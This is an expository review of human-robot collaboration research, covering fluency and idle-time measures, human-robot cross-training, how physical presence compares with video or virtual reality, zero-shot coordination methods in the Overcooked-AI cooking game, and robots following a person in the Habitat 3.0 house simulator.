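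Suppose a person washes two cups and a robot puts each clean cup on a shelf. Every wash and every trip to the shelf takes five seconds.

| Seconds | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Washes first cup | Waits |
| 5–6 | Waits | Waits |
| 6–8 | Waits | Shelves first cup |
| 8–11 | Washes second cup | Shelves first cup |
| 11–13 | Washes second cup | Waits |
| 13–15 | Waits | Waits |
| 15–20 | Waits | Shelves second cup |

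The person hesitates for three seconds after the first cup, perhaps to see what the robot will do, and waits seven seconds at the end. Her idle time is therefore 10 seconds, or 50 per cent of the total. The robot is idle for 10 seconds too. They work at the same time for 3 seconds, or 15 per cent. The robot starts one second after the first cup is clean and two seconds after the second, so the functional delays add up to 3 seconds. The measures are connected:

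concurrent time = total time − human idle time − robot idle time + time when both are idle

Here that is 20 − 10 − 10 + 3 = 3 seconds.

If the person goes straight on to the second cup and the robot starts as soon as each cup is ready, the job takes 15 seconds, although neither partner works any faster. Each is idle for 5 seconds, their work overlaps for 5 seconds, and there is no delay.

An improvement on one measure can be misleading, because the team as a whole may be worse off. If the robot in this improved version needed ten seconds for each trip, the whole job would take 25 seconds. The robot would be idle for 20 per cent of that time, down from 33 per cent, but the person would be idle for 60 per cent, up from 33.

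Comparisons between laboratories are also difficult because researchers do not always count the same things. *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) reports 24.33 per cent human idle time, 30.83 per cent robot idle time, 3.86 per cent with both idle and 30.74 per cent concurrent activity in a real assembly task. Under the definitions above, the first three figures would imply 48.7 per cent concurrent activity, so the study must have divided up the time differently. It also counted the robot's perception time as idle, although perception is useful work even when the robot looks idle to the person.

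### Acting before the partner has finished

A robot can reduce waiting by starting its part before its human partner has finished. Hoffman and Breazeal tested this in *Effects of Anticipatory Action on Human-Robot Teamwork Efficiency, Fluency, and Perception of Team* (2007). People without special training worked with a simulated robot that either anticipated their actions or only reacted to what had already happened. The anticipating robot's early actions were chosen by weighing confidence that an action would be right against the risk of being wrong. Teams with this robot had better best-case efficiency, and people gave it more credit for the team's fluency and success. Several fluency measures also differed between the two groups.

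Suppose a robot saves two seconds by going to the shelf early if it has guessed correctly, but loses six if it has to turn back. If the robot has a probability p of being right, the average saving is 2p − 6(1 − p) seconds, which is positive only when p is above 75 per cent. A robot trained with a simulated partner who is more predictable than real people will be overconfident when it works with them, and will set off early too often.

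Anticipation can also help physical robots. *An NMPC-ECBF Framework for Dynamic Motion Planning and Execution* (2023) describes a robot that helps a person with a screwdriver task. Predicting the person's hand movement let the robot plan its path while the hand was still moving, rather than after it had reached the place where they were to interact. The total time fell from 19.0 to 14.6 seconds, close to the 14 seconds that two people needed for the same task, and both partners spent less time idle. This was one short task with an easily predictable movement, so prediction would probably save less time in a kitchen with many unfinished jobs.

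Adapting to a person sometimes makes a robot slower. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compared a robot that carried out a fixed plan with one that kept estimating the person's goals and adjusting its movements. The fixed robot finished its part in 46.4 seconds on average and the adaptive one in 64.6, but people spent significantly less time idle with the adaptive robot, and their own total task time did not differ significantly. People who want a robot to stay out of their way may prefer the adaptive one, but a factory manager concerned with output may not. The fixed robot would rank higher in a simulation that scores only the robot's completion time.

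### Swapping roles with a virtual robot

Robots can also learn a particular person's habits before working with them. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, borrowed a method from human teams, whose members sometimes practise one another's jobs to learn what to expect. In their experiment, a person placed screws in three positions and an industrial robot arm drilled them. Some people wanted to place all the screws before any drilling began, and others wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as it was in place.

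The robot's knowledge has two parts. The first, T(s, a, s′), is the probability that the workbench will go from state s to state s′ when the robot takes action a, which depends on what the person does. The second, R(s, a), is the reward for taking action a in state s. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot calculates the policy with the highest expected reward under its current T and R.
2. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills them according to this policy. The program records what the person does and updates T.
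3. In the rotation phase, they swap. The person now drills, and the robot places screws by drawing actions at random from T, so it behaves as it expects her to behave. Each time she drills in a certain state, the program adds a fixed amount r to the reward for that action: R(s, a) ← R(s, a) + r.
4. The robot calculates a new policy from the updated values.

The first update is mostly counting. Suppose the designers first guess that the person is equally likely to place the next screw or to wait, and give this guess the weight of four observations, two for each option. If she places the next screw all three times in the forward phase, the estimated probability that she will place it rises from 2/4 to 5/7, or 71 per cent. A heavier starting weight would make the robot adapt more slowly, which helps if the designers know people's habits well but is otherwise harmful.

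Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of training. One group did cross-training. In the comparison group, the person always placed the screws, the robot always drilled, and the person rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad. Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, used these ratings as rewards. Both groups trained on a computer, where the person controlled a virtual humanlike robot that worked beside a virtual copy of the arm. Before training, the researchers asked each person how she preferred to do the task, then started the robot with a policy that clearly conflicted with that preference so that it would have something to learn.

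After training, people stated what they wanted the robot to do at each stage. The robot's policy matched 96 per cent of these choices after cross-training and 75 per cent after marking. Nikolaidis and Shah also calculated how uncertain the robot remained about the person's next move, using the entropy rate

H = −Σₛ μ(s) Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) log T(s, π(s), s′)

where π(s) is the robot's action in state s and μ(s) is the share of time spent in that state. With logarithms to base 2, a state in which two moves are equally likely contributes one bit of uncertainty before weighting, and a state in which one of them has a 90 per cent chance contributes 0.47. Among the 28 people who kept to the same preference throughout, this uncertainty fell significantly more with cross-training.

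Everyone then did the task with the physical arm, which followed the policy it had learned on the computer. Eight cameras tracked a glove on the person's hand. Nikolaidis and Shah compared fluency only among the 20 people who wanted to place one screw while the robot drilled another, because people who prefer to take turns always have more idle time.

| Average time with the physical arm | Cross-training | Marking |
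|---|---|---|
| Person and robot both moving | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

Concurrent motion was 71 per cent higher after cross-training, and the robot was idle for half as long. Nikolaidis and Shah report that people's idle time was 41 per cent lower, but their averages give a reduction of 29 per cent. The reported figure probably comes from the reverse comparison, since people in the comparison group were idle for 41 per cent longer than those in the cross-training group.

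The person who timed the videos did not know the purpose of the study or which group each participant was in, which makes the measurements of human idle time and concurrent motion more credible. People who had cross-trained also reported more trust in the robot to do the right thing at the right time (3.84 on a five-point scale, against 2.82 for the others). Some of the others stood back and waited while the arm was moving, either because they were unsure what the robot would do or because it had learned the wrong preference.

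It is less clear that swapping roles caused the improvement. A person who drills the screws herself shows the robot exactly which action she wants, whereas the robot learns from a bad mark only that one action was wrong. A third group that demonstrated the drilling without swapping roles could have shown whether the swap added anything beyond the demonstration. The cross-training sessions also lasted slightly longer, and the researchers could not measure by how much. The size of the benefit is uncertain too, because the fluency comparison had only 20 people and its p-values were between 0.02 and 0.04.

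Still, an advantage that people and robots gained on a computer persisted when they worked with a real arm. The task made this fairly easy, because the policy only had to decide which screw to drill and when. A tracking system supplied the position of the person's hand, so little depended on realistic friction or contact. More importantly, the robot trained with a real person and learned that person's habits directly instead of relying on a simulated partner. No group trained with the physical arm, so the experiment does not show whether that would have worked better.

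The method needs a separate model for each person. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) notes that complex tasks would require many rounds of training, which people may find tedious. Alternatively, the robot could identify which of several known types of partner it is working with. That would save time for people who fit a type, but someone with unusual habits would get a robot trained on other people's habits.

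### The same robot in the room, on video and in a headset

In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (2011), Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues tested the effect of physical presence by keeping a robot's behaviour the same and changing only how people encountered it. People moved books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on a live video feed. They readily greeted it and cooperated with it in both settings, but they were more likely to comply with an unusual request, to throw books in the bin, when the robot was in the room. They also gave the physical robot more personal space.

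A video test could have predicted whether people would cooperate on the ordinary task, but not how far they would trust the robot when it gave a strange instruction. Bainbridge and colleagues treated compliance as a sign of trust, though people may also find it harder to refuse a person or robot standing nearby.

Li's *The Benefit of Being Physically Present* (2015) reviewed 33 experiments that compared physical robots with robots or characters on a screen. Physically present robots were generally more persuasive, and people perceived them more positively. People responded no differently to a video of a real robot than to an animated character on a screen, so filming a robot evidently does not by itself make a screen test more realistic. Li counted how many effects went in each direction but did not calculate an average effect size, so the review does not show how much to correct the results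 of a screen test.

Unlike a robot on a screen, a robot in a headset appears to stand on the same floor as the person. In the headset experiment that Dallas and colleagues cite, people let a robot come closer in the real world than in virtual reality. But in the book-moving experiment, people kept further from the physical robot than from the one on video. So simulation can increase or decrease the distance people keep, depending on the kind of simulation. One possible reason is that a robot on a monitor cannot bump into anyone, while a robot in a headset seems able to and its exact distance is hard to judge. In the cross-training experiment, the distance people kept from the same physical arm also varied with the training they had received. A single conversion factor from virtual to real distance is therefore unlikely to work.

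Task performance may be similar in simulated and real settings even when people's behaviour differs, as in the server-guarding experiment. The on-screen group, rather than the group in the real buildings, saw the robots as teammates. This seems to conflict with Li's finding that people think more highly of physical robots, but the group in the real buildings mostly saw the robots on video feeds, so the physical robots were usually not present with them. A simulation that lets people walk beside a robot may give them more contact with it than the real job does.

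In the joint Simon task, which measures fast reactions, Stenzel and colleagues found the effect with a robot in the room, and separate studies reviewed by Cavicchi and colleagues found it with robot hands on a screen. The effects point in the same direction, but the tasks differ too much to compare the sizes of the effects. Such comparisons can be misleading, as the experiments with waving cats show. When the cues were images, the cat on a screen produced an effect of 6 milliseconds and the real cat produced none. Perhaps the cat on the screen was harder to ignore because it appeared beside the images, while the real one sat at the edge of people's vision.

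Harada, Arima and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of virtual interactions through avatar agents on the joint Simon effect*, moved the task into virtual reality. Pairs of students sat in separate rooms, wore headsets and controlled avatars with box-shaped heads and bodies. Each student reached out to touch a virtual button when a square of their assigned colour appeared. The partner was a real person, not a robot, so the study tests only how the headset and avatar influence the effect.

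When they worked together, the 18 students in the analysis took 805 milliseconds to respond if the square was on the same side as their button and 821 if it was on the other side. When they worked alone, the times were 799 and 809. The delay when the square was on the other side was statistically significant only with a partner, and Harada and colleagues concluded that interacting through avatars produces the joint Simon effect. But a direct comparison of the two delays gave a p-value of 0.577, which is no good evidence that the partner made a difference. Each person had at most eight usable trials of each kind, compared with more than a hundred in the experiment with the robot torso. Everyone also worked alone first, so the effect of the partner can't be separated from the effect of practice.

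A second experiment with 44 students added markers that showed where the partner was looking, but the markers did not change the effect. In other joint tasks, people have worked better when they could see their partner's gaze. People searching a display together, for example, could use it to decide which areas to skip. In Harada and colleagues' task, each person could do her part without knowing where her partner was looking.

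Harada and colleagues also cite an earlier headset experiment in which the effect was weaker when people could see only an avatar's hands. Many virtual-reality programs show only floating hands because the controllers track nothing else. A robot that responds to how a person turns her shoulders or shifts her weight would not get those cues in such a program, and the person would not get them from an avatar partner.

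## Overcooked: cooking with a partner in a grid kitchen

Overcooked is a commercial video game about running a busy kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, simplified it into a research version, Overcooked-AI, in which a trained agent and a partner make soup together. The agent is a cartoon chef with no robot body. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, count over 700 papers that use Overcooked-AI to study zero-shot coordination, in which an agent works with a new partner without practising together first.

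### The rules

Two cooks share a kitchen laid out as a grid. At every time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or interact with the square in front. Interacting can mean taking an onion or a dish from a dispenser that never runs out, putting something on a counter or in a pot, or serving a soup. A soup needs three onions and 20 time steps of cooking. A cook then puts the soup in a dish and takes it to the serving area, which earns the team 20 points.

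Cooks can also block each other. According to *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024), a cook cannot enter a square the other occupies, and if both try to enter the same square, neither moves.

Carroll and colleagues designed five kitchens:

| Kitchen | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The space is so small that the cooks easily collide |
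| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is closer to some things than others, so they should divide the work to suit |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks travel round a ring between opposite corners |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the middle counter is quicker than carrying them round it |

Later studies changed the length of the game, the ingredients and the scoring, so scores are comparable only within a study.

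### Two cooks in a corridor

In Coordination Ring, a cook who picks up an onion in the bottom left corner can reach the pots by going up and round clockwise, or right and round anticlockwise. Both routes work, as long as the other cook isn't coming the opposite way. Suppose the corridor is one square wide and a game produces this many soups (the numbers are invented):

| | Partner goes clockwise | Partner goes anticlockwise |
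|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 10 | 2 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 2 | 10 |

In self-play, the agent trains with a copy of itself as its partner. Early in training, both might go clockwise 55 per cent of the time by chance. Going clockwise then yields 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 = 6.4 soups on average, and going anticlockwise yields 5.6. Training makes the better-rewarded direction more common, which increases its advantage, until both copies always go clockwise and make 10 soups. A second training run that starts at 45 per cent clockwise ends with both copies always going anticlockwise. Each agent makes 10 soups with its own copy, two with the agent from the other run, and an average of six with people who choose either direction equally often.

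A more flexible agent could watch which way its partner sets off and go the same way. Suppose that, because of the delay, the pair makes nine soups whichever way the partner goes. Self-play never rewards this, because an agent paired with a copy of itself can make ten without waiting. If a share q of the training partners go clockwise, an agent that always goes clockwise averages 2 + 8q soups. This is less than nine only when q is below 87.5 per cent, so the agent has a reason to learn to adapt only if more than 12.5 per cent of its training partners go the other way.

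Carroll and colleagues saw this clash in the actual game. In each part of the task, their self-play agents could usually handle only one direction of movement, clockwise or anticlockwise, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. Self-play causes less trouble in competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent.

### Training with a copy or a cloned human

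Let J(π, p, k) be the expected return when policy π cooks with partner p in kitchen k. Self-play looks for the policy that maximises J(π, π, k). Carroll and colleagues compared this with maximising J(π, h, k), where h is a model of a person.

They produced h by behaviour cloning, which trains a network on recordings to predict what a person would do next. For each kitchen, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and divided them into two sets. They made a clone from each set, using one to train the agent and the other to test it. The clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place. In most kitchens, the agent had to begin training with self-play and gradually switch to playing with the clone. Otherwise it never learned to cook well and left the work to its partner.

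Self-play agents scored far lower with the test clone than with copies of themselves, and they struggled to match an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained with one another in a population of three had the same problem. The agent trained with a clone did much better than both kinds.

Sixty people then played in all five kitchens, each with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent again came first overall, but by a smaller margin. It led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best rival in the other two. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people narrowed the gap by adapting. In Cramped Room, for example, self-play agents always took the same route to the serving area, even when someone was standing in it. People learned to keep clear, but the clone could not. Testing with the simulated partner therefore made self-play look worse than it was with people, the opposite of the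 bias from the over-cooperative simulated customers described earlier.

The two tests did not use exactly the same agents, because Carroll and colleagues improved the training settings after the human study and updated only the simulated results. They also excluded 41 games. In many of these, people mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what would make it fail. Some people would also test a home robot's limits. With the uncooperative games included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), though its advantage over the population-trained agent remained.

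### Training with many partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a way to produce varied partners without recording anyone. Their method, fictitious co-play, has three steps:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. They start from different random settings, so they can end up with different habits.
2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners, from hopeless to expert.
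3. Freeze these partners and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the set.

The new agent maximises the average of J(π, p, k) over all partners p in the set. Because the partners no longer learn, the agent has to adapt to them.

Including unskilled partners made a large difference. The table shows the average number of soups per game with partners not used in training.

| Test partner | Trained with all three versions | Trained with final versions only |
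|---|---|---|
| Clone of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

With all three kinds of test partner, fictitious co-play also did better than self-play, training a population together and training with a clone. It did better than training with a clone even when the test partner was a clone.

The main results held when the agents played one-minute games with 114 people. Fictitious co-play scored highest, the clone-trained agent beat self-play, and leaving out the less skilled training partners again lowered the score. Strouse and colleagues also found that their agent used the two pots about equally often, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

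But partners that differ in habits and skill may still all have the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen with onions and tomatoes where onion soup takes fewer moves. Every partner trained for the highest score makes onion soup, so an agent trained with them spoils the plan of a person who dislikes onions and starts a tomato soup. The remedy is to also train the agent with partners whose preferences lower the score.

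Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, looked for partners with incompatible habits. Each new partner had to score well with a copy of itself but badly with earlier partners. A partner can learn to do this unhelpfully by putting a plate somewhere odd as a signal, then doing nothing for the rest of the game if the other cook doesn't respond. Sarkar and colleagues discouraged this sabotage by sometimes replacing the other cook with the partner's copy partway through a game, so that sabotage also lowered the partner's score with its copy.

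Playing with 25 people in Coordination Ring, the agent scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.08 for a self-play agent and 3.25 for an expert human partner. The habits of 20 of the 25 people were closest to those of the first partner, which came from ordinary self-play. But nobody followed one set of habits throughout, so even an agent trained for the most common habits would have met unfamiliar behaviour.

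### Training in many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might work better if one agent had to learn many kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), using a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their agent maximises the average of J(π, π, k) over kitchens k, so it still trains only with a copy of itself. They kept the five standard kitchens out of training.

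Training in many different kitchens helps prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. Jha and colleagues argue that an agent trained in one kitchen learns a fixed sequence, such as walking to the third square from the left and interacting. When the positions of the onions and pots keep changing, the agent has to learn the structure of the task, and that knowledge still applies when a partner does something unexpected.

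Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report evidence that fits this explanation in *OvercookedV2*. They found that agents fail with new partners in the original game largely because of poor state coverage, which means they end up in situations they rarely or never saw in training. For example, an agent that always goes clockwise with its copy never meets anyone coming the other way, so it has not learned how to respond. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Their new version includes tasks that an agent cannot solve through broad experience alone, and some of these require partners to establish a way of signalling during play. Carroll and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for the success of their clone-trained agent, but thought it unlikely.

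In simulation, Jha and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs of the same method. Cross-kitchen training scored higher on average over the five standard kitchens than self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T. E3T is a form of self-play that makes the partner take some random actions and trains a network to predict what the partner will do. In 100 other new kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero.

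The agents' ranking changed when they played with people. Eighty participants played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, and the cross-kitchen agent scored significantly higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T. E3T had trained in these kitchens and the cross-kitchen agent had not, but this was also true in the simulated test in the standard kitchens.

One possible reason is that each method had different simulated partners. If every run of a method settles on clockwise movement, its agents can work well together even if they can't adapt to anyone else. Jha and colleagues checked for this by also pairing agents from different methods, and cross-kitchen training still did better in their analysis. They suggest that their agent made fewer soups with people because it adapted even to poor human strategies.

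### Varying partners and kitchens together

Zhang and colleagues combined the two approaches. They first trained self-play partners across many kitchens and saved them at early, middle and late stages. A new agent then trained with these partners, again across many kitchens, to maximise

average over k and p of J(π, p, k) − λL

where L is the error in predicting the next state of the kitchen, and λ sets how much that error counts. The agent makes this prediction from what it has seen so far and its own next action. Since the next state also depends on what the partner does, a good prediction requires some information about the partner. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's team had tried to combine varied partners and kitchens with standard networks but did not get good results. Removing the prediction task from the new method lowered its score with unfamiliar agents.

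The trained agent can adjust to a partner's skill. In one Coordination Ring situation, the top pot holds two onions, the right pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, it usually puts the onion in the nearer right pot, which the partner can then fill. With a less skilled partner, it tends to put the onion in the top pot, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

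This method ranked first in all three of Zhang and colleagues' tests, which paired agents with partners from separate training runs, with models trained to imitate people, and with 73 real people. Each person played one game with each of six agents, in random order, in either the Coordination Ring or the Counter Circuit kitchen. But the comparison did not include E3T, which in 2025 had scored higher with people than cross-kitchen training, so it is not clear that the new method is the best available.

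More varied training partners are not necessarily better. Zhang and colleagues calculated how differently the partners in each training set act in the same situation, where zero means that they all act alike. The average over the five kitchens was 0.299 for their own partners and 0.429 for those produced by Sarkar and colleagues' method, whose agent scored lower with people. Experience of many kitchens and the prediction task may have contributed more to the combined method's success than this kind of variety.

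### Where the best simulated score led to the worst choice

Zhang and colleagues found the same winner in each test, but Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *CooT*, got a very different order with people. Their agent uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to read its last five games with a partner and adjust its play without further training. They compared it with three other methods in Coordination Ring:

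| Method | Points with simulated partners | Points with 36 people |
|---|---|---|
| Population with hidden preferences | 41.1 | 40.5 |
| Population trained for varied behaviour | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| CooT | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Imitation of trained agents | 26.2 | 51.0 |

Spearman's rank correlation between the two columns is −0.4. The method with the highest simulated score did worst with people, scoring 23 points less than CooT, or slightly more than one soup per game.

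However, the simulated scores of the top three methods are too close to establish their order, although their results with people differed considerably. The first method led CooT by less than three points in simulation, and its score varied by about 10 points between training runs.

The tests also differed in ways that could favour different methods. The simulated partners had fixed preferences, such as avoiding dishes or standing still, while people could adapt. Each person played eight rounds in a row with the same agent, long enough for both to learn. The choice of simulated partners may also have affected the results, as it did in ZSC-Eval.

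### Preferred partners and high scores

People sometimes prefer an agent with which they score lower. In Jha and colleagues' study, people scored higher with E3T but gave better ratings to the cross-kitchen agent. It collided with them less often, and they found it more adaptive and less frustrating. In the CooT study, people scored 51.0 with the imitation agent and 40.5 with the agent trained on hidden preferences, but they rated the imitation agent lower for collaboration (2.0 against 2.7).

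Such comparisons cannot easily show what people liked, because the agents differed in many ways. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, avoided this problem by using a single policy with settings that encourage or discourage particular jobs, such as delivering dishes or putting onions in the pot. The 116 participants chose the settings in some rounds, and in others saw settings they could not change or saw none.

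With the score held constant, people rated an agent whose settings they could change 1.55 points more effective and 1.39 points more enjoyable, on a 21-step scale, than one whose settings were hidden. These effects were slightly larger than that of one extra soup, which raised each rating by about 1.25 points. When people could see the settings but not change them, they found the agent more predictable, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable.

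In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. That seems plausible, but some people may not have known which settings scored best.

Task difficulty also affects which agents people prefer. In *Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Shrutika and colleagues (2024) gave 16 people four agents that used a language model to offer different amounts of spoken or written guidance. In the easy kitchen, over half preferred the agent that never communicated, although teams scored lowest with it. In harder kitchens, people were more interested in agents that offered help.

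Scores and preferences can also agree. In Zhang and colleagues' questionnaires, people rated the highest-scoring agent as the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in their way.

### What a real kitchen would change

None of these studies used a physical robot. Liu and colleagues call their agent a robot, but it is a chef on a screen, and Wang, Chuang and colleagues note that they did not test settings with realistic perception and movement. The failure of self-play seems likely to carry over, since a physical body would not help an agent handle a partner's unfamiliar habits. The ranking of the methods is much less certain to carry over.

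Timing alone could change which policy is best. Strouse and colleagues' games ran at five steps a second, so a blocked move lost a fifth of a second, and both cooks moved at the same speed. A real robot may need several seconds to stop, back up and turn round. If these delays meant that adapting made only six soups instead of nine in the corridor example, adapting would never be better than always going in the more common direction. Always going clockwise makes 2 + 8q soups, which is at least six when half or more of the partners go clockwise. When fewer than half do, always going anticlockwise makes more than six. The robot should then keep to the more common direction and let the person, who can turn faster, go round it. An agent trained in the grid could have learned to adapt instead.

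Collisions also matter more outside the game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that its agent had the fewest collisions per delivery in games with 40 people, and Jha and colleagues also counted collisions. These counts may be more useful to robot designers than the number of soups delivered, but they record blocked moves between cartoon chefs, and people would probably not repeatedly walk into a heavy machine to test its response.

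The game also doesn't test handling or perception. The agent knows where everything is, and its actions never fail. One soup takes nine interactions: picking up and placing three onions, taking a dish, filling it and serving it. A robot that performed each of these correctly 95 per cent of the time would complete only 63 per cent of soups without a mistake. A dropped onion would also put the agent in a situation that the grid never produces, so even a policy trained in billions of kitchens could again suffer from poor state coverage. Habitat 3.0 tries population training in a simulated house with continuous movement instead of a grid, but its robot is still simulated.

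## Habitat 3.0: tidying a simulated house with a robot

Habitat is a series of simulators from Meta's AI research laboratory. The early versions put robots alone in houses, and in one of them navigation policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding along walls. *Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023) added avatars that either software or a real person can steer. The robot is a simulated Spot, a four-legged machine with an arm, made by Boston Dynamics. In one task, it finds the avatar and follows it round the house. In the other, it tidies up with the avatar, much as in the living-room example but with only two objects to put away.

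Speed, cost and safety are the usual reasons for using simulation. Meta's *Introducing Habitat 3.0* (2023) adds that moving a real robot to another house takes far longer than loading another simulated house. The platform has 211 houses, most of them modelled on real ones. Puig and colleagues used 59 and kept 22 of those out of training.

### An avatar built for speed

Each avatar has a skeleton and a skin. The skeleton is a set of bones linked by rotating joints, and the simulator uses it to set the pose and detect collisions. The skin is a surface that moves with the bones and affects only what the cameras see. Both come from SMPL-X, a statistical model of the human body that describes a pose with 109 numbers and a body shape with 10. Calculating new bodies during training would be slow, so Puig and colleagues calculated 12 in advance.

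The movements are stored too. For walking, a path planner picks a series of points on the floor. The avatar turns on the spot to face the next point, then moves straight towards it while the program replays one recorded walking cycle. For reaching, the program stores poses with the hand at different positions around the body. It draws a straight line from the hand to the object and blends the nearest stored poses along that line. When the hand arrives, the program attaches the object to it.

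On a single graphics card, Habitat 3.0 runs 16 environments, each with one avatar and one robot, at about 1,190 frames a second in total. Replacing the avatar with a second robot raises this to 1,345, so simulating a person is only slightly slower. Training a robot to follow the avatar still took about 200 million steps, or roughly four days on four graphics cards.

| Shortcut | What it leaves out |
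|---|---|
| 12 stored bodies | Most of the variety in people's builds, and the way skin changes shape as the body bends |
| One repeated walking cycle, with turns on the spot | Slowing down, sidestepping and curving into a turn |
| Stored reaching poses with the feet still | Stepping or leaning towards an object; the method fails if the object is too near or too far |
| Objects that attach to the hand | Weight, grip, slipping and fumbling |
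| A top speed of 2.5 metres a second | Ordinary walking pace, which is about half that |

Some of these omissions hardly matter for deciding who fetches which object, but the way the avatar walks is a more serious problem. It turns on the spot without first showing where it is about to go, so the robot cannot learn to use the head turns and weight shifts that emergent coordination depends on.

A real person can also control the avatar with a keyboard and mouse or a virtual-reality headset. One computer runs the simulation and the robot's policy, while the person's device only displays the scene and reads the controls, so the tool works even in a web browser. The tool records each session, and researchers can replay the recording from any camera position. The person sees markers pointing towards the objects they have to move. Puig and colleagues acknowledge that this information differs from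 what the software-driven avatar receives.

### Finding and following

In the person-following task, the robot starts at least five metres from the avatar in a house it has never seen. The avatar walks to one random place after another, taking the shortest route each time. The robot has to find the avatar, then stay between one and two metres away and face it. The robot has no map, but it has a depth camera, a detector that reports whether a person is in view, and a signal that always gives the avatar's distance and direction, even through walls.

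At each step, the robot's reward is

r = 10 × success + r_distance + 3 × r_orientation − 0.1

The distance term is 2 when the robot is in the right range, and otherwise rewards movement towards that range. The orientation term applies only within three metres and is highest when the robot faces the avatar directly. A robot in the ideal position therefore earns 2 + 3 − 0.1 = 4.9 points a step, before any bonus. To succeed, the robot must spend at least 400 steps in the right position. The formula has no penalty for hitting the avatar. A collision ends the attempt, so the robot loses only the points it could have earned afterwards, however light or hard the contact.

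Puig and colleagues compared the trained policy with a hand-written expert that knew the map and the avatar's position. The expert took the shortest path to the avatar and backed away whenever the two came within 1.5 metres of each other.

| Measure | Trained policy | Hand-written expert |
|---|---|---|
| Found the avatar | 97% | 100% |
| Efficiency of the search | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Share of possible following time | 0.44 | 0.51 |
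| Episodes ending in a collision | 51% | 52% |

Search efficiency compares the robot with an ideal searcher that knows in advance where the avatar will walk. If the ideal searcher needs 100 steps and the robot needs 154, the robot scores 0.65. The score for following the avatar counts all steps lost after a collision as steps not spent following, so it is partly a second measure of collisions.

The 97 per cent also depends on the signal that works through walls. Without it, the policy found the avatar in 76 per cent of episodes. Scofano, Sampieri and colleagues (2024), in *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation*, reran the policy and counted how often it both found the avatar and followed it for the full 400 steps. It did so in 55 per cent of episodes with the signal and 40 per cent without.

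### What the collision rate would mean at home

An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps. *Robots Ask the Way* (Sacco, Scofano and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same speed setting, reports that an avatar covers about 30 centimetres per step, so it could walk about 450 metres in a full episode. If the risk were constant and half of such walks ended in a collision, the robot would hit the person about once every 600 metres. Someone who walked 300 metres a day around the house with the robot behind her would be hit about every other day. This is a rough estimate, but no household would accept a heavy machine that hit people anywhere near that often.

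The avatar causes some of the collisions. The expert knew exactly where the avatar was and backed away from it, yet it collided just as often as the trained policy. Scofano and colleagues point out that the avatar can see the robot and still walk into it. When they gave the avatar a standard collision-avoidance method without changing the robot's policy, collisions fell from 57 to 37 per cent for their own following policy, and full success rose from 43 to 48 per cent.

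Collision rates also depend on the avatars' speed. Sacco and colleagues tested the original type of policy in houses with three avatars, and 80 per cent of episodes ended in a collision with one of them. When they halved the avatars' speed from 2.5 to 1.25 metres a second, this fell to 49 per cent. They slowed the avatars to imitate larger rooms, but the lower speed is also close to a normal walking pace.

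Some robots still collide often even when the avatars are more lifelike. In *TrackVLA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a simulator on Habitat 3.0 in which the avatars avoid collisions and walk at 1.0 to 1.5 metres a second. In the simplest following task, 1.65 per cent of their model's episodes ended in a collision, compared with 40 to 43 per cent for three rival methods. Their model's rate rose to 17.1 per cent when the house contained other avatars that looked identical to the target.

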